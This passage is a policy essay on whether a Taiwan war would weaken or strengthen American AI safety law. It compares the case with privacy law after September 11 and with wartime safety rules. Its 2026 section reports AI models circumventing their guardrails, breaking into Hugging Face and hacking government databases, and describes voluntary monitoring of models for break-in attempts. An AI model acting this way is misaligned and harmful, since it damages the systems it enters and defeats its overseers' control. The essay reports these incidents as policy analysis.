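Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index on the size of the American lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity. Abiri attributes this to cheaper training methods, the open release of models and the movement of researchers between companies and countries. The figures are now almost two years old, and small gaps on a popularity ranking can hide large gaps on difficult work.

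A Taiwan war could also make a lead last longer than it did in 2024. If TSMC's shipments stopped, the country with the most advanced chips already installed would keep that advantage until new factories opened, unless its rival found ways to do more with fewer chips, as Chinese developers did under American export controls. Even a short lead could matter in a war that lasted months. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive military benefits.

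His evidence that rules do little to slow development is weaker. He writes that some companies find clear rules helpful, and that environmental standards gave rise to the carmakers Tesla and BYD rather than killing the auto industry. Cars are a distant comparison, and Tesla also had generous public subsidies. The American laws are better evidence. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't need the state's permission to train or release a model. Suspending such a law would save some staff time and reduce legal risk, which is a small gain in a crisis as serious as a blockade.

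Abiri's last argument, the most relevant to a war, is that lightly governed models would give adversaries tools for cyberattacks and propaganda in the near term, make biological weapons easier to build later, and eventually leave governments with systems they could not control. If a Chinese spy stole an American model early in a war, the theft would be a military loss as well as a safety failure. This argument supports strong security and testing more than it supports public reporting.

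### What "safety" means in American, European and Chinese policy

Even where leaders in several countries securitize AI, their institutions may turn the same fear into different rules. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) studies this in official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each government's texts, Guo and Zhang built a network linking words that appeared together within a 15-word window more often than chance would explain. They took the best-connected words as signs of what the government saw as the problem, and words linked to other well-connected words as signs of how it meant to act. They also ranked words by how distinctively they appeared near "safety", on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match.

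| Texts | Best-connected word | Words central to enforcement | Closest word to "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | risk (0.388) | education, employment, finance | robustness (0.383) |
| European Union | high risk (0.367) | conformity assessment, notified body (an outside certifier), quality management | health (0.517) |
| China | *anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) | generated content, labelling | stability (0.242) |

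Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same terms for different things. European officials certify products, American officials manage how well systems perform in each sector, and Chinese officials control services that could disturb social order. They think these differences would hinder cooperation even among governments that sincerely wanted it.

The American result needs the most caution. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so part of the collection describes a policy that no longer exists. The link between "safety" and "robustness" is also weak, because Guo and Zhang found "robustness" in only 15 windows, as many as a single use of the word would produce. They acknowledge that texts may differ from enforcement. Their American texts also deal mostly with civilian life.

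The finding that existing institutions shape the response still helps with the forecast. After a war scare, the European Union could add requirements to its existing certification system for AI. The United States has no federal regulator of frontier AI, so it would more likely respond through agencies that already manage contracts, enforce export controls or have emergency powers. In a war over Taiwan, those would mainly be the Defense and Commerce Departments.

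### Whether safety advocates should talk about security

An advocate who wants stricter rules on frontier AI has to decide whether to present the problem as a threat to the nation. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. Security language moves decisions about AI to the military, the intelligence agencies and the president's advisers.
2. Those bodies value speed and secrecy more than public debate.
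3. Security language draws attention to foreign enemies and so strengthens the idea of a race with China.
4. People who believe in the race see safety rules as a handicap.

Attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to call environmental damage a security threat are a precedent. Wæver quotes the researcher Richard Moss, who warned that the label invites centralized responses by powerful state bodies, which suit an armed attack but not most environmental problems. The renamed AI institutes are some evidence that the label need not have this effect, since both stayed in civilian departments. But they were renamed in peacetime, and a defense secretary would have a much stronger claim to take charge of AI once American ships were under fire.

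The premise that securitization favors speed and secrecy is better supported for secrecy than for speed. An intelligence agency that discovered how to trick a model into revealing attack code would have good reason to hide the method, whereas a safety researcher might want to publish it. But a commander has reason to reject a system that fails in battle, even if that causes delay, so some advocates prefer to talk about reliability.

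The link between security language and enemies looks stronger. Wæver, following Buzan, notes that environmental harm is mostly unintentional, while security politics developed around contests between opposing wills. He also cites Dan Deudney, who feared that security language would bring in "us vs. them" thinking, and notes that looking for threats abroad distracts people from their own part in the problem. Harm from a model that escapes its developer's control would, like pollution, be mostly unintentional. During a blockade, however, the obvious enemy would be China. Whether the public then saw safety rules as a handicap would depend on whether it accepted the race argument that Abiri attacks.

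Advocates who favor security language have a case of their own:

1. Ordinary politics gives too little protection against severe AI harm.
2. Security language brings attention and money that other arguments do not.
3. It gives officials access to legal powers that already exist.
4. Advocates can keep the focus on the danger of AI itself.

Floyd argues that when a real existential threat remains and ordinary politics has failed to deal with it, securitizing the issue becomes an obligation, not merely an option. She has since written a book on that duty, the subject of a BISA conference session, *Author meets critics* (2024). Congress's record supports the premise that ordinary politics has fallen short on AI, though three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk without declaring any emergency. An advocate who relied on Floyd's reasoning would still have to show that AI poses a real existential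 threat, which experts dispute.

Treating AI as a matter of national survival could plausibly bring attention and money. Buzan, as Wæver quotes him, said that the idea of national security has "enormous power" to mobilize a society. Emergency powers could also help, since a president might use them to order tests of a model without waiting for Congress. But the president could also use them to demand faster delivery of that model.

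The weakest premise in the case for securitizing AI is that advocates could keep the focus where they wanted it. In Wæver's account, only elites with institutional authority can speak effectively for national security, and power holders can use the national security label to take control of an issue. Lobbyists and researchers could persuade a president that AI was dangerous and then have no say in what he did about it. This risk would be greatest in a war, when he would also be hearing daily from generals who wanted the technology.

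Advocates can raise security concerns without calling for emergency measures. Abiri argues for regulation on security grounds but wants ordinary law that legislators can amend. An advocate could likewise tell Congress that a stolen model would help China, and ask for audits and incident reports in a normal bill. In peacetime, this approach avoids most of the dangers that Wæver describes, but it gives up the speed of emergency action.

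Once a war had started, officials would use security language whatever advocates did. Wæver describes how Western governments negotiated with Eastern leaders during the détente of the 1970s and 1980s over which matters counted as security and which belonged to normal exchange. Advocates could bargain in the same way over a wartime AI bill. They could ask Congress to limit exemptions to systems in military use, to keep incident reports going to a civilian agency under seal, and to set an expiry date for the exemptions.

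## Privacy law after September 11

Congress has put expiry dates on emergency measures before, in the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the same weeks, Congress lost interest in bills that would have made companies protect personal information online. Their fate is the main test of the premise that a security shock stalls pending regulation. The commercial internet in 2001, like frontier AI now, was a new industry that federal law left mostly to regulate itself, and a federal agency had recently asked Congress to legislate.

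### The request for a law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In the late 1990s it urged websites to post privacy policies, because it could then punish companies that broke their promises. It also let companies know that it would not seek a general privacy law if they made progress voluntarily.

In May 2000 the FTC decided that websites were adopting privacy protections too slowly on their own. It had surveyed sites to see how many followed four principles: telling visitors what data the site collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see and correct it, and keeping it secure. According to *Internet Privacy* (Smith 2002), a report written for Congress, 20 percent of randomly visited sites and 42 percent of the 100 most popular ones followed all four. The FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress to make the principles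 binding on commercial sites. One of the dissenters, Orson Swindle, called the FTC's report "embarrassingly flawed" in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*.

For about a year, a federal internet privacy law looked possible. In a September 1999 poll about the coming century, 29 percent of Americans named loss of privacy as their first or second concern, more than named terrorism or world war. State legislatures had considered more than 400 privacy bills. Several bills on commercial websites were before Congress in 2001, and Senator Ernest Hollings, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on internet privacy that July. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Bill Clinton's chief counselor for privacy, recalls in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* that enactment "seemed a distinct possibility".

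Support for privacy laws also showed signs of weakening before the attacks. Swire acknowledges that the Clinton administration backed privacy laws for children's, medical and financial data but was not ready in 2000 to back one for the whole internet. A 1999 law had just required banks to send their customers privacy notices. Cate (2001) reports in *Privacy and Other Civil Liberties in the United States After September 11* that some 40,000 institutions had mailed about 2 billion of these notices by the middle of 2001, and that fewer than 1 percent of recipients appear to have responded. Cate, a law professor who wrote within weeks of the attacks, thought this experience had already made legislators less enthusiastic about privacy laws.

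### What Congress and the FTC did next

On 4 October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to back the request that the FTC had made under his predecessor. In Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, he gave these reasons:

- The bank notices had shown how hard it was to write a broad privacy law that worked.
- The FTC's own advisers could not agree on how to apply the principles of access and security.
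- A law for websites alone would miss the larger amount of data that companies collected offline.
- Nobody knew enough about the costs, which mattered more now that the internet was growing more slowly.
- The FTC could do a great deal under existing law.

None of these reasons concerned terrorism. Muris discussed the attacks at length but called national security "outside the purview" of the FTC. He also promised to spend 50 percent more on privacy and proposed a national do-not-call list. Even so, eWeek's *Privacy May Suffer in Wake of Attacks* (2001) described the outlook for internet privacy legislation as suddenly "gloomy", because lawmakers who had championed it were about to pass new surveillance powers.

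Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress his proposals on 19 September and asked for a vote within a week, but Congress took five weeks. The House passed the final Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66 on 24 October, the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October. The act was 342 pages long and amended fifteen existing statutes. Cate writes that the final text had no committee report and only a few minutes of floor debate.

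Its main surveillance clauses let investigators:

- follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single "roving" wiretap order;
- record whom a person contacted online, though not what they wrote, with little judicial oversight;
- pass information from wiretaps and grand juries to intelligence officers;
- obtain business records for terrorism investigations with a secret court order, under a clause known as section 215.

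Many of these ideas were older than the attacks. Justice Department lawyers had spent years drafting a bill to expand police surveillance of the internet, and Congress had responded coolly to it in July 2000, according to Infowarrior's *How 9/11 attacks reshaped U.S. privacy debate*. Robert Barr, a Republican congressman and privacy advocate, accused the department of taking advantage of an emergency, according to Spiked's *Online insecurity* (2001). In the fall of 2000, leading Republicans had complained that a bill before Congress to make it harder for the police to read e-mail did not protect privacy enough. A year later, most of them voted for a law that made it easier.

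The bills to regulate companies took longer to fail. In April 2002, seven months after the attacks, Hollings introduced the Online Personal Privacy Act with co-sponsors from both parties. It would have required websites to get customers' consent before collecting sensitive data, such as medical and financial details. Customers could also have refused the collection of other data, seen their own records and sued over violations. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in May by 15 votes to 8, according to Datamation's *Controversial Online Privacy Bill Advances In Senate*. Hollings reportedly won the approval by promising to support a Republican colleague's bill against junk e-mail (vLex's *Commerce Committee Chairman's Privacy Bill Advances To Full Senate Vote* (2002)).

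Hollings's online privacy bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. In September 2002 an aide to Hollings doubted that it would, because senators were busy with thirteen spending bills, the coming elections and homeland security (Gaudin, 2002, *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate*). A House subcommittee held one hearing on a broader bill that also covered offline data. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. Swire writes that nothing came close to passage in those years, which slightly understates how far Hollings's bill got. He adds that once companies no longer feared a law, many of their voluntary privacy programs weakened too.

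### How much the attacks explain

The FTC would probably have dropped its request even without the attacks. The 3 to 2 majority depended on the previous chairman, Robert Pitofsky, and President Bush had replaced him with Muris, a believer in free markets. Muris said the plan he announced in October had taken four months to develop, so work on it began before the attacks. Cate also records that Muris had already signaled a preference for enforcing existing laws. But Muris had been noncommittal at his confirmation hearing, so the attacks may have made his decision easier by removing most of the pressure from Congress.

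The case that the attacks stalled the bills in Congress is stronger. Cate describes a "freeze" on virtually all legislation unrelated to terrorism in the fall of 2001, and a change of attitude that hurt the privacy bills in particular. Investigators had traced the hijackers through the records of banks, airlines, landlords and flight schools, so commercial data now looked useful for catching terrorists, and restricting its collection looked less attractive. Swire similarly argues that after the attacks, officials wanted agencies to share as much information as possible, and Congress lost interest in limiting how companies used it. Even Pitofsky, who had asked for the law, told a reporter that most people would accept some invasions of privacy to expose terrorists.

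Public opinion had shifted the same way. In 1998 the Pew Research Center found 29 percent of Americans willing to give up civil liberties to fight terrorism, and in October 2001 it found 55 percent. President Bush's approval had also risen to about 90 percent.

But some opponents of the bills had objections unrelated to the attacks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that the Hollings bill would harm electronic commerce and single out internet companies (CCIA (2002)). Another trade group raised a security concern, but it was that hackers could exploit customers' right to see their records. The committee vote fell nearly along party lines, and Republicans controlled the House and the White House. A study published by the Hoover Institution found that after the attacks party leaders compromised on security issues but kept to their usual positions on matters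 such as taxes and health care. If consumer privacy was more like taxes than security, the Hollings bill would have faced much the same opposition in a peaceful year.

Later events also suggest that the attacks were not the main cause of the bills' failure. By 2006, privacy was again an important political issue, and anger over warrantless wiretapping helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress. The Obama administration later proposed a privacy bill of rights for online commerce. Yet when Swire wrote in 2013, the United States still had no general privacy law, although most other large economies did. If the attacks had been the only obstacle, Congress should have passed one once the fear had faded. The delay may have ended the best chance of passing one, because by the time the fear faded, online advertising had grown into a large industry that depended on personal data. But the FTC's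 split vote, Clinton's hesitation and the industry's opposition suggest that the bills would more likely than not have failed even without the attacks. The attacks probably prevented a debate on them in the fall of 2001 and perhaps a vote in the full Senate.

Experts interviewed ten years later also disagreed about what the attacks had changed. In *How 9/11 changed privacy* (Schwartz, 2011), Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said they "accelerated trends" in government surveillance but created nothing new. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought they left Americans with much less privacy from their government. Richard Thomas, formerly Britain's information commissioner, did not consider them a major factor in the public's growing interest in data protection, which he attributed to technology. Harper and Thomas were discussing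 different things, so both could be right. The attacks clearly and quickly affected the limits on government, but their effect on the rules for companies was weaker and less certain.

### What Congress took back, and when

Congress began to restrain the government again within about a year. In November 2002 it passed the E-Government Act, which requires federal agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy a computer system that handles personal information. The assessment states what the agency will collect, why, and who will see it. But national security systems are exempt, and in the same month Congress passed the Homeland Security Act, which made it easier for internet providers to give the government their customers' data in an emergency.

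The next reversal concerned Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to search huge quantities of ordinary people's data, including records of purchases, travel and phone calls, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose conviction for lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned on appeal. In May 2003 the Defense Department promised to protect privacy and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. Poindexter resigned that summer after a dispute over another project, a market in which traders would have bet on future terrorist attacks. Congress cut off the program's funding in September 2003 (Northouse, 2006). The New York Review of Books ranked the decision among the most notable victories for privacy since September 11. The vote did not stop the government's other data-mining projects.

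The expiry dates at first achieved less than their supporters had hoped. House members who were uneasy about the Patriot Act had insisted that sixteen of its surveillance provisions lapse at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent in March 2006. It gave the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, new expiry dates, which it extended repeatedly, eventually to June 2015.

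In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was using the business records clause, section 215, to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorize this. The clause expired on 1 June, and the next day President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the agency would need a court order to get those linked to a specific search term.

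This history broadly fits the ratchet effect, the claim that government powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards but not to their former size. Ending the bulk collection took almost fourteen years and required a leak, for which prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act. The expiry date still mattered because it forced Congress to vote, so the program's defenders could not wait for the anger to pass. Without the leak, Congress would probably have renewed the clause again, as it had several times while the program was secret.

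### States kept legislating

While Congress was preoccupied with security, California wrote privacy rules for companies. In September 2002 it passed the first state law requiring organizations to tell people when hackers might have obtained their sensitive data. Earlier that year, intruders had broken into a computer system that held state employees' payroll records. The law took effect in July 2003. By 2013, when Swire wrote, almost every other state had copied the idea. He credits these laws with greatly boosting the practice of privacy, because companies had to hire lawyers and security experts when something went wrong.

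In 2003 California also passed its Online Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in July 2004. It required any commercial website that collected personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it. This covered little more than the first of the FTC's four principles, but few large sites could realistically exclude Californians, so the law had effects far beyond the state. The law might not have survived if Congress had passed the Hollings bill, which would have overridden even stricter state privacy laws (Internet News' *Hollings Wants Consumers to Opt-In to Online Privacy*).

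Federal privacy regulation of companies did not stop entirely either. The FTC opened its do-not-call list in 2003, and Congress passed a law on junk e-mail that December, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Medical privacy rules that predated the attacks stayed on schedule, and most health plans had to comply by April 2003. Richard Lyon, a lawyer for technology companies, recalled in a speech that a speaker from Washington had told a September 2001 conference that privacy was "in the icebox". *Clients' Views on Privacy and Security After September 11* (Lyon, 2003) concluded that events had proved her wrong about business. Lyon relied on informal conversations with clients and colleagues, but the rules he described were real, and his clients were spending money to comply with them.

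### What carries over to AI law

After the September 11 attacks, Congress quickly loosened privacy limits on the government, while existing rules for companies stayed in force and proposed ones stalled. If that pattern held in a Taiwan war, the AI rules most at risk would be those limiting how the military and intelligence agencies use a model. SB 53's requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents would be safer, because suspending them would do almost nothing to help a commander.

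Existing privacy rules for private bodies did give way, however, where the government wanted something those bodies had. A federal law protects students' records, and an investigator would ordinarily have needed a subpoena to see them. Cate reports that after the attacks the Education Department told colleges they were free to hand the records over. The government would want much more than records from AI developers, including their models, their engineers and perhaps their computing capacity. A reporting rule that delayed a military release would obstruct the government in a way that a website's privacy policy never did. In that respect, the privacy case understates the risk to AI safety law.

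A stalled federal bill is the outcome most easily repeated in a war over Taiwan. Like the Hollings bill, the FRONTIER Act faces a divided industry and a dispute over state law that began in peacetime. A war could keep it off the Senate floor for a year, and historians would then disagree about whether it would have passed without the war. A committee still approved the Hollings bill eight months after the attacks, so a short crisis need not stop committee work. A longer war could do more damage, especially if disrupted trade also left Congress with an economic emergency.

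Privacy polls suggest that voters' interest in AI might not protect AI safety bills. In 1999, privacy topped the list of Americans' worries about the new century, but two years later most people were ready to trade civil liberties for safety from terrorism. New harm from identity theft and the loss of records by companies and governments revived interest in privacy. Interest in AI safety may revive more easily, since AI models have already caused incidents and might cause more during a war. A leak like Snowden's is harder to count on, because SB 53 does not list disclosures to the press among those it protects.

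The analogy is least reliable for state laws. In 2002 nobody in Washington claimed that California's data breach law was helping the enemy. The White House, by contrast, opposed state AI laws before any Taiwan war, and it could cite a Chinese attack as a new reason to override them. AI legislation also covers a handful of companies that already supply the military or could do so. California's law applied to almost every business with a customer database, so no single contract could have made much difference to it.

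Voluntary commitments could weaken first. Swire's account suggests that companies kept up their privacy programs partly because Congress might otherwise have legislated. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force, and its signatories would have less reason to honor it if a war made a federal AI law unlikely. Audit and incident-reporting requirements already in state law would not depend on the threat of a federal law, but the first mandatory audits in Illinois are not due until 2028.

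## When wars and security shocks produce stricter safety rules

The Congress that let the online privacy bills lapse in 2002 made safety rules much stricter in other fields. Ten weeks after September 11, it made airport screening a federal responsibility, and by the following June it required every laboratory that kept anthrax bacteria to register with the government. Laws like these are the best evidence against the pessimistic forecast. If a Taiwan war affected AI in the same way, frontier developers could have more safety duties afterward than they have now.

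### What wars leave behind

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that a government spends more, hires more people and takes on new powers during a war or depression, and reverses only part of this growth afterwards. In a later summary, *Government Growth*, he explains that wartime powers tend to survive in statutes, agency decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Opinion shifts too, and many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had accepted it by 1945.

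Higgs's own figures show a weakness in the theory. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet its government's spending rose from 10.4 percent of GDP in 1913 to 64.1 percent in 1996, the highest share among the six countries he lists. The wars may explain the timing of growth better than the total, since Sweden's share barely changed between 1913 and 1920 while Britain's doubled from 12.7 to 26.2 percent. The evidence also depends on the measure used. According to the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank sympathetic to Higgs, the number of federal employees rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, growing more slowly than the American population. Other economists object that Higgs's dislike of large government influences the theory and leads him to neglect rival explanations.

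Even if Higgs is right that governments keep power after a crisis, his ratchet theory doesn't predict whether that power would help or harm AI safety. A wartime duty to test AI models might outlast the war, but so might a wartime power to commandeer them.

The political scientist David Mayhew made a related argument about legislation in *Wars and American Politics* (2005), which concludes that the War of 1812, the war with Mexico, the Civil War and the two world wars produced policy changes with lasting effects, new political issues and durable shifts in the parties. An article in American Heritage goes further, claiming that every constitutional extension of the vote in the United States came during or right after a great war.

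One objection is that these wars were mostly long and very large, so we can learn little from them about a blockade that ends in two months. It is also hard to know which laws would have passed anyway. Women had campaigned for the vote for some seventy years before the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920, and the First World War may have affected only when they won it. The *American Heritage* article also counts the Cold War as a single war, and over four decades a country will pass many laws for unrelated reasons.

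Howell, Jackman and Rogowski argue in *The Wartime President* that war strengthens the president when it leads the public and members of Congress to put national concerns ahead of local ones. If they are right, whether war brings stricter AI rules depends heavily on whether the president wants them. President Trump has mostly not wanted them. But Congress has sometimes imposed safety rules on a reluctant wartime president.

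### Britain's munitions workers

In the spring of 1915 the British army ran short of artillery shells. The government set up a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George, banned strikes in war industries, suspended many union rules and let factories exceed the legal limits on working hours. Some munitions workers, many of them women, soon worked 70 hours a week or more.

That September, Lloyd George appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, hours and anything else that affected workers' health and "physical efficiency". The committee recommended shorter hours, an end to most Sunday work, and factory canteens. One of its investigators, the physiologist H. M. Vernon, tracked workers' output as their hours changed and found that shorter weeks often reduced it little or not at all. A century later, the economist John Pencavel reanalyzed the committee's data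 and found that output rose in proportion to hours only up to about 49 hours a week, after which each extra hour added less and less.

The committee could only advise, and many firms were slow to listen. But in 1916 Parliament gave the Home Secretary power to order factories to provide canteens, washing rooms and protective clothing, and this power outlasted the war. The committee's research continued under the Industrial Fatigue Research Board from 1918. This resembles the pattern Higgs described, although the power the government kept here protected people.

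Workers gained this protection because tired workers made fewer shells. When safety conflicted with output, the ministry chose output. It required a factory in Silvertown, a crowded district of east London, to purify TNT despite the owner's objections. In January 1917 the factory exploded, killing 73 people.

### Airports, pathogens and chemical plants

Before September 11, American airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. The pay was so low that annual turnover among screeners exceeded 100 percent at many large airports, congressional auditors found in 2000. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration in 1996 to certify the screening companies, but the agency had no final rule in force when the hijackers passed through security with knives.

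The Senate voted 100 to 0 in October 2001 to make airport screeners federal employees. President Bush and House Republicans preferred private contractors under closer federal supervision, but gave way. The law that Bush signed on 19 November created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put its own screeners in almost every commercial airport. The law also let airports apply, from November 2004, to return to private screeners under TSA supervision, but few have done so.

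The controls on pathogens followed a second attack in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. A 1996 law already regulated the shipment of dangerous pathogens between laboratories, but laboratories that only kept them did not have to report them, so the government had no complete list of who had anthrax. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required anyone who held a listed pathogen or toxin to register, secure it and submit staff to background checks. The rules remain in force. They also turned out to fit the threat well, since the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

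Rules on research itself were much weaker. In 2003 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to spread. The Fink report relied mostly on scientists to do the reviewing and proposed a federal board to advise them. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in 2004, but gave it no power to stop an experiment or a publication. In 2011 the board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, but it reversed itself a few months later. The government did not adopt a general policy on reviewing such research until March 2012, and the policy applied only to work that the government funded or carried out.

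Security rules for chemical plants took almost as long, although few doubted that terrorists could blow one up. A Senate committee unanimously approved a security bill by Senator Jon Corzine in July 2002. Industry groups then lobbied against it, several Republican supporters withdrew, and the full Senate never voted. The Environmental Protection Agency considered using its existing powers over chemical accidents, but the administration dropped the idea and later gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security. In October 2006, Congress let that department regulate high-risk plants through a clause in a spending bill. The clause was due to expire after three years, and it barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, such as a switch to a safer chemical.

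Congress kept renewing the program until July 2023. The House then voted almost unanimously to extend it again, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the department lost its authority to enforce the rules.

### When a shock produces a rule

These cases suggest that strict rules are more likely when what the government regulates is itself the danger, the rule doesn't slow production that the war or emergency requires, and some agency wants to do the regulating. The table adds the privacy bills of 2001 and 2002 for comparison.

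| Proposed rule | Was the regulated thing the danger? | Did it spare essential work? | Did an agency want the job? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions workers' health, 1915 | Partly: exhaustion threatened the supply of shells | Yes, it often raised output | Yes, the Ministry of Munitions | Advice, then a lasting welfare power |
| Federal airport screening, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Congress created one | Law in ten weeks; still in force |
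| Pathogen controls, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes, health officials already ran the 1996 rules | Law in about nine months; still in force |
| Review of dual-use research, 2003 | Yes | Disputed, since it could delay vaccine research | Only an advisory board | No general policy until 2012 |
| Chemical plant security, 2002 | Yes | Disputed by industry | Yes, but the administration held it back | Law in five years; lapsed in 2023 |
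| Online privacy, 2001 | No | No, investigators wanted the data | The FTC withdrew its request | No law |

Six cases cannot prove that these conditions cause stricter rules, especially since most were chosen because they led to a rule. Still, the laws that passed fastest met the conditions most fully, and the disputed ones took years or failed. The airport case shows that an agency does not have to exist beforehand if Congress is united enough to create one.

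Existing plans also helped produce stricter rules, because legislators have little time to develop new ones after a shock. Congress regulated pathogens by extending a 1996 law, and it had been trying to improve airport screening for years. Similarly, Justice Department lawyers had already drafted many of the Patriot Act's ideas.

### The executive order of June 2026

The year 2026 is a good test because AI itself became a source of alarm. In the spring, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in computer code, so criminals or a hostile state might use it to break into important systems. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) gives this as one reason the Trump administration moved away from its hands-off policy. Two others were evidence that advanced models had circumvented their guardrails and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic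 over military use. He does not list the Iran war as a reason.

In May, the administration prepared an executive order that would have given officials 90 days to review new models before release. Hours before the planned signing, David Sacks warned Trump that the order would slow innovation, and Trump withdrew it. *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* (Shein, 2026) reports that aides had cut the review to 30 days by the time Trump met Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 1 June, and that he signed the revised order the next day. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described the private, unannounced signing as a sign that the administration was still divided.

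Under the signed order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, leads the design of a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a threshold that the NSA also helps set becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for both the test and the access scheme, and reports that the order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

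Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create any mandatory license or approval for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns its clients that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice. It also warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, because the criteria are secret. That secrecy also has drawbacks for the public, which a later section discusses.

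The order largely fits the three conditions. The danger came from the models, and the NSA got a job close to its existing work. The review also had to avoid slowing production, so its length became the main point of dispute. A 90-day wait looked like a handicap in the race with China, and officials could accept 30 days only if the review was voluntary. A wartime administration would probably accept even less delay than this peacetime one.

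### The political effect of the agent incidents

Alarm about AI grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Other developers disclosed similar incidents, and news reports described models hacking into government databases. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk of xAI, asked for more government oversight. Airlines and their contractors had not pushed for regulation after the September 11 attacks, so in this respect conditions were more favorable to new rules for AI.

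Congress still passed nothing. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not* (2026) contrasts the delay with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when presidents and opposing majorities in Congress acted together quickly. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the October recess until members had voted on safeguards. Johnson replied that if Congress rushed, "we will lose the race to China" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Proposals ranged from public reporting and audits to Senator Bernie Sanders' ban on superintelligent AI, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus behind any of them.

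The most detailed attempt came on 29 September. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. As Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes it, the board would have set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
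- put a safety plan in place;
- report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own catastrophic risk bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. But he thought Warner's bill gave the board too much power, wanted "independent judges" involved, and insisted that a federal law also deal with the states. He too described AI as a race with China. Another Republican, Senator Josh Hawley, instead called for mandatory testing of models on national security grounds.

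The same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

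Each signatory promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous skills and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team would check whether its controls and monitoring worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would independently assess the same things, and a board committee would receive reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord named no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The White House added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

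By the three conditions, the incidents should have produced more than they did. The models were clearly the danger, and the Commerce Department already had a testing body, CAISI. But the president did not want the rule, and the Senate was not united enough to pass it without him. Bush signed the airport law ten weeks after September 11, but more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in there was still no federal statute. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congress, since the terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people and the AI agents had killed nobody. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington at once if AI caused a "catastrophic event".

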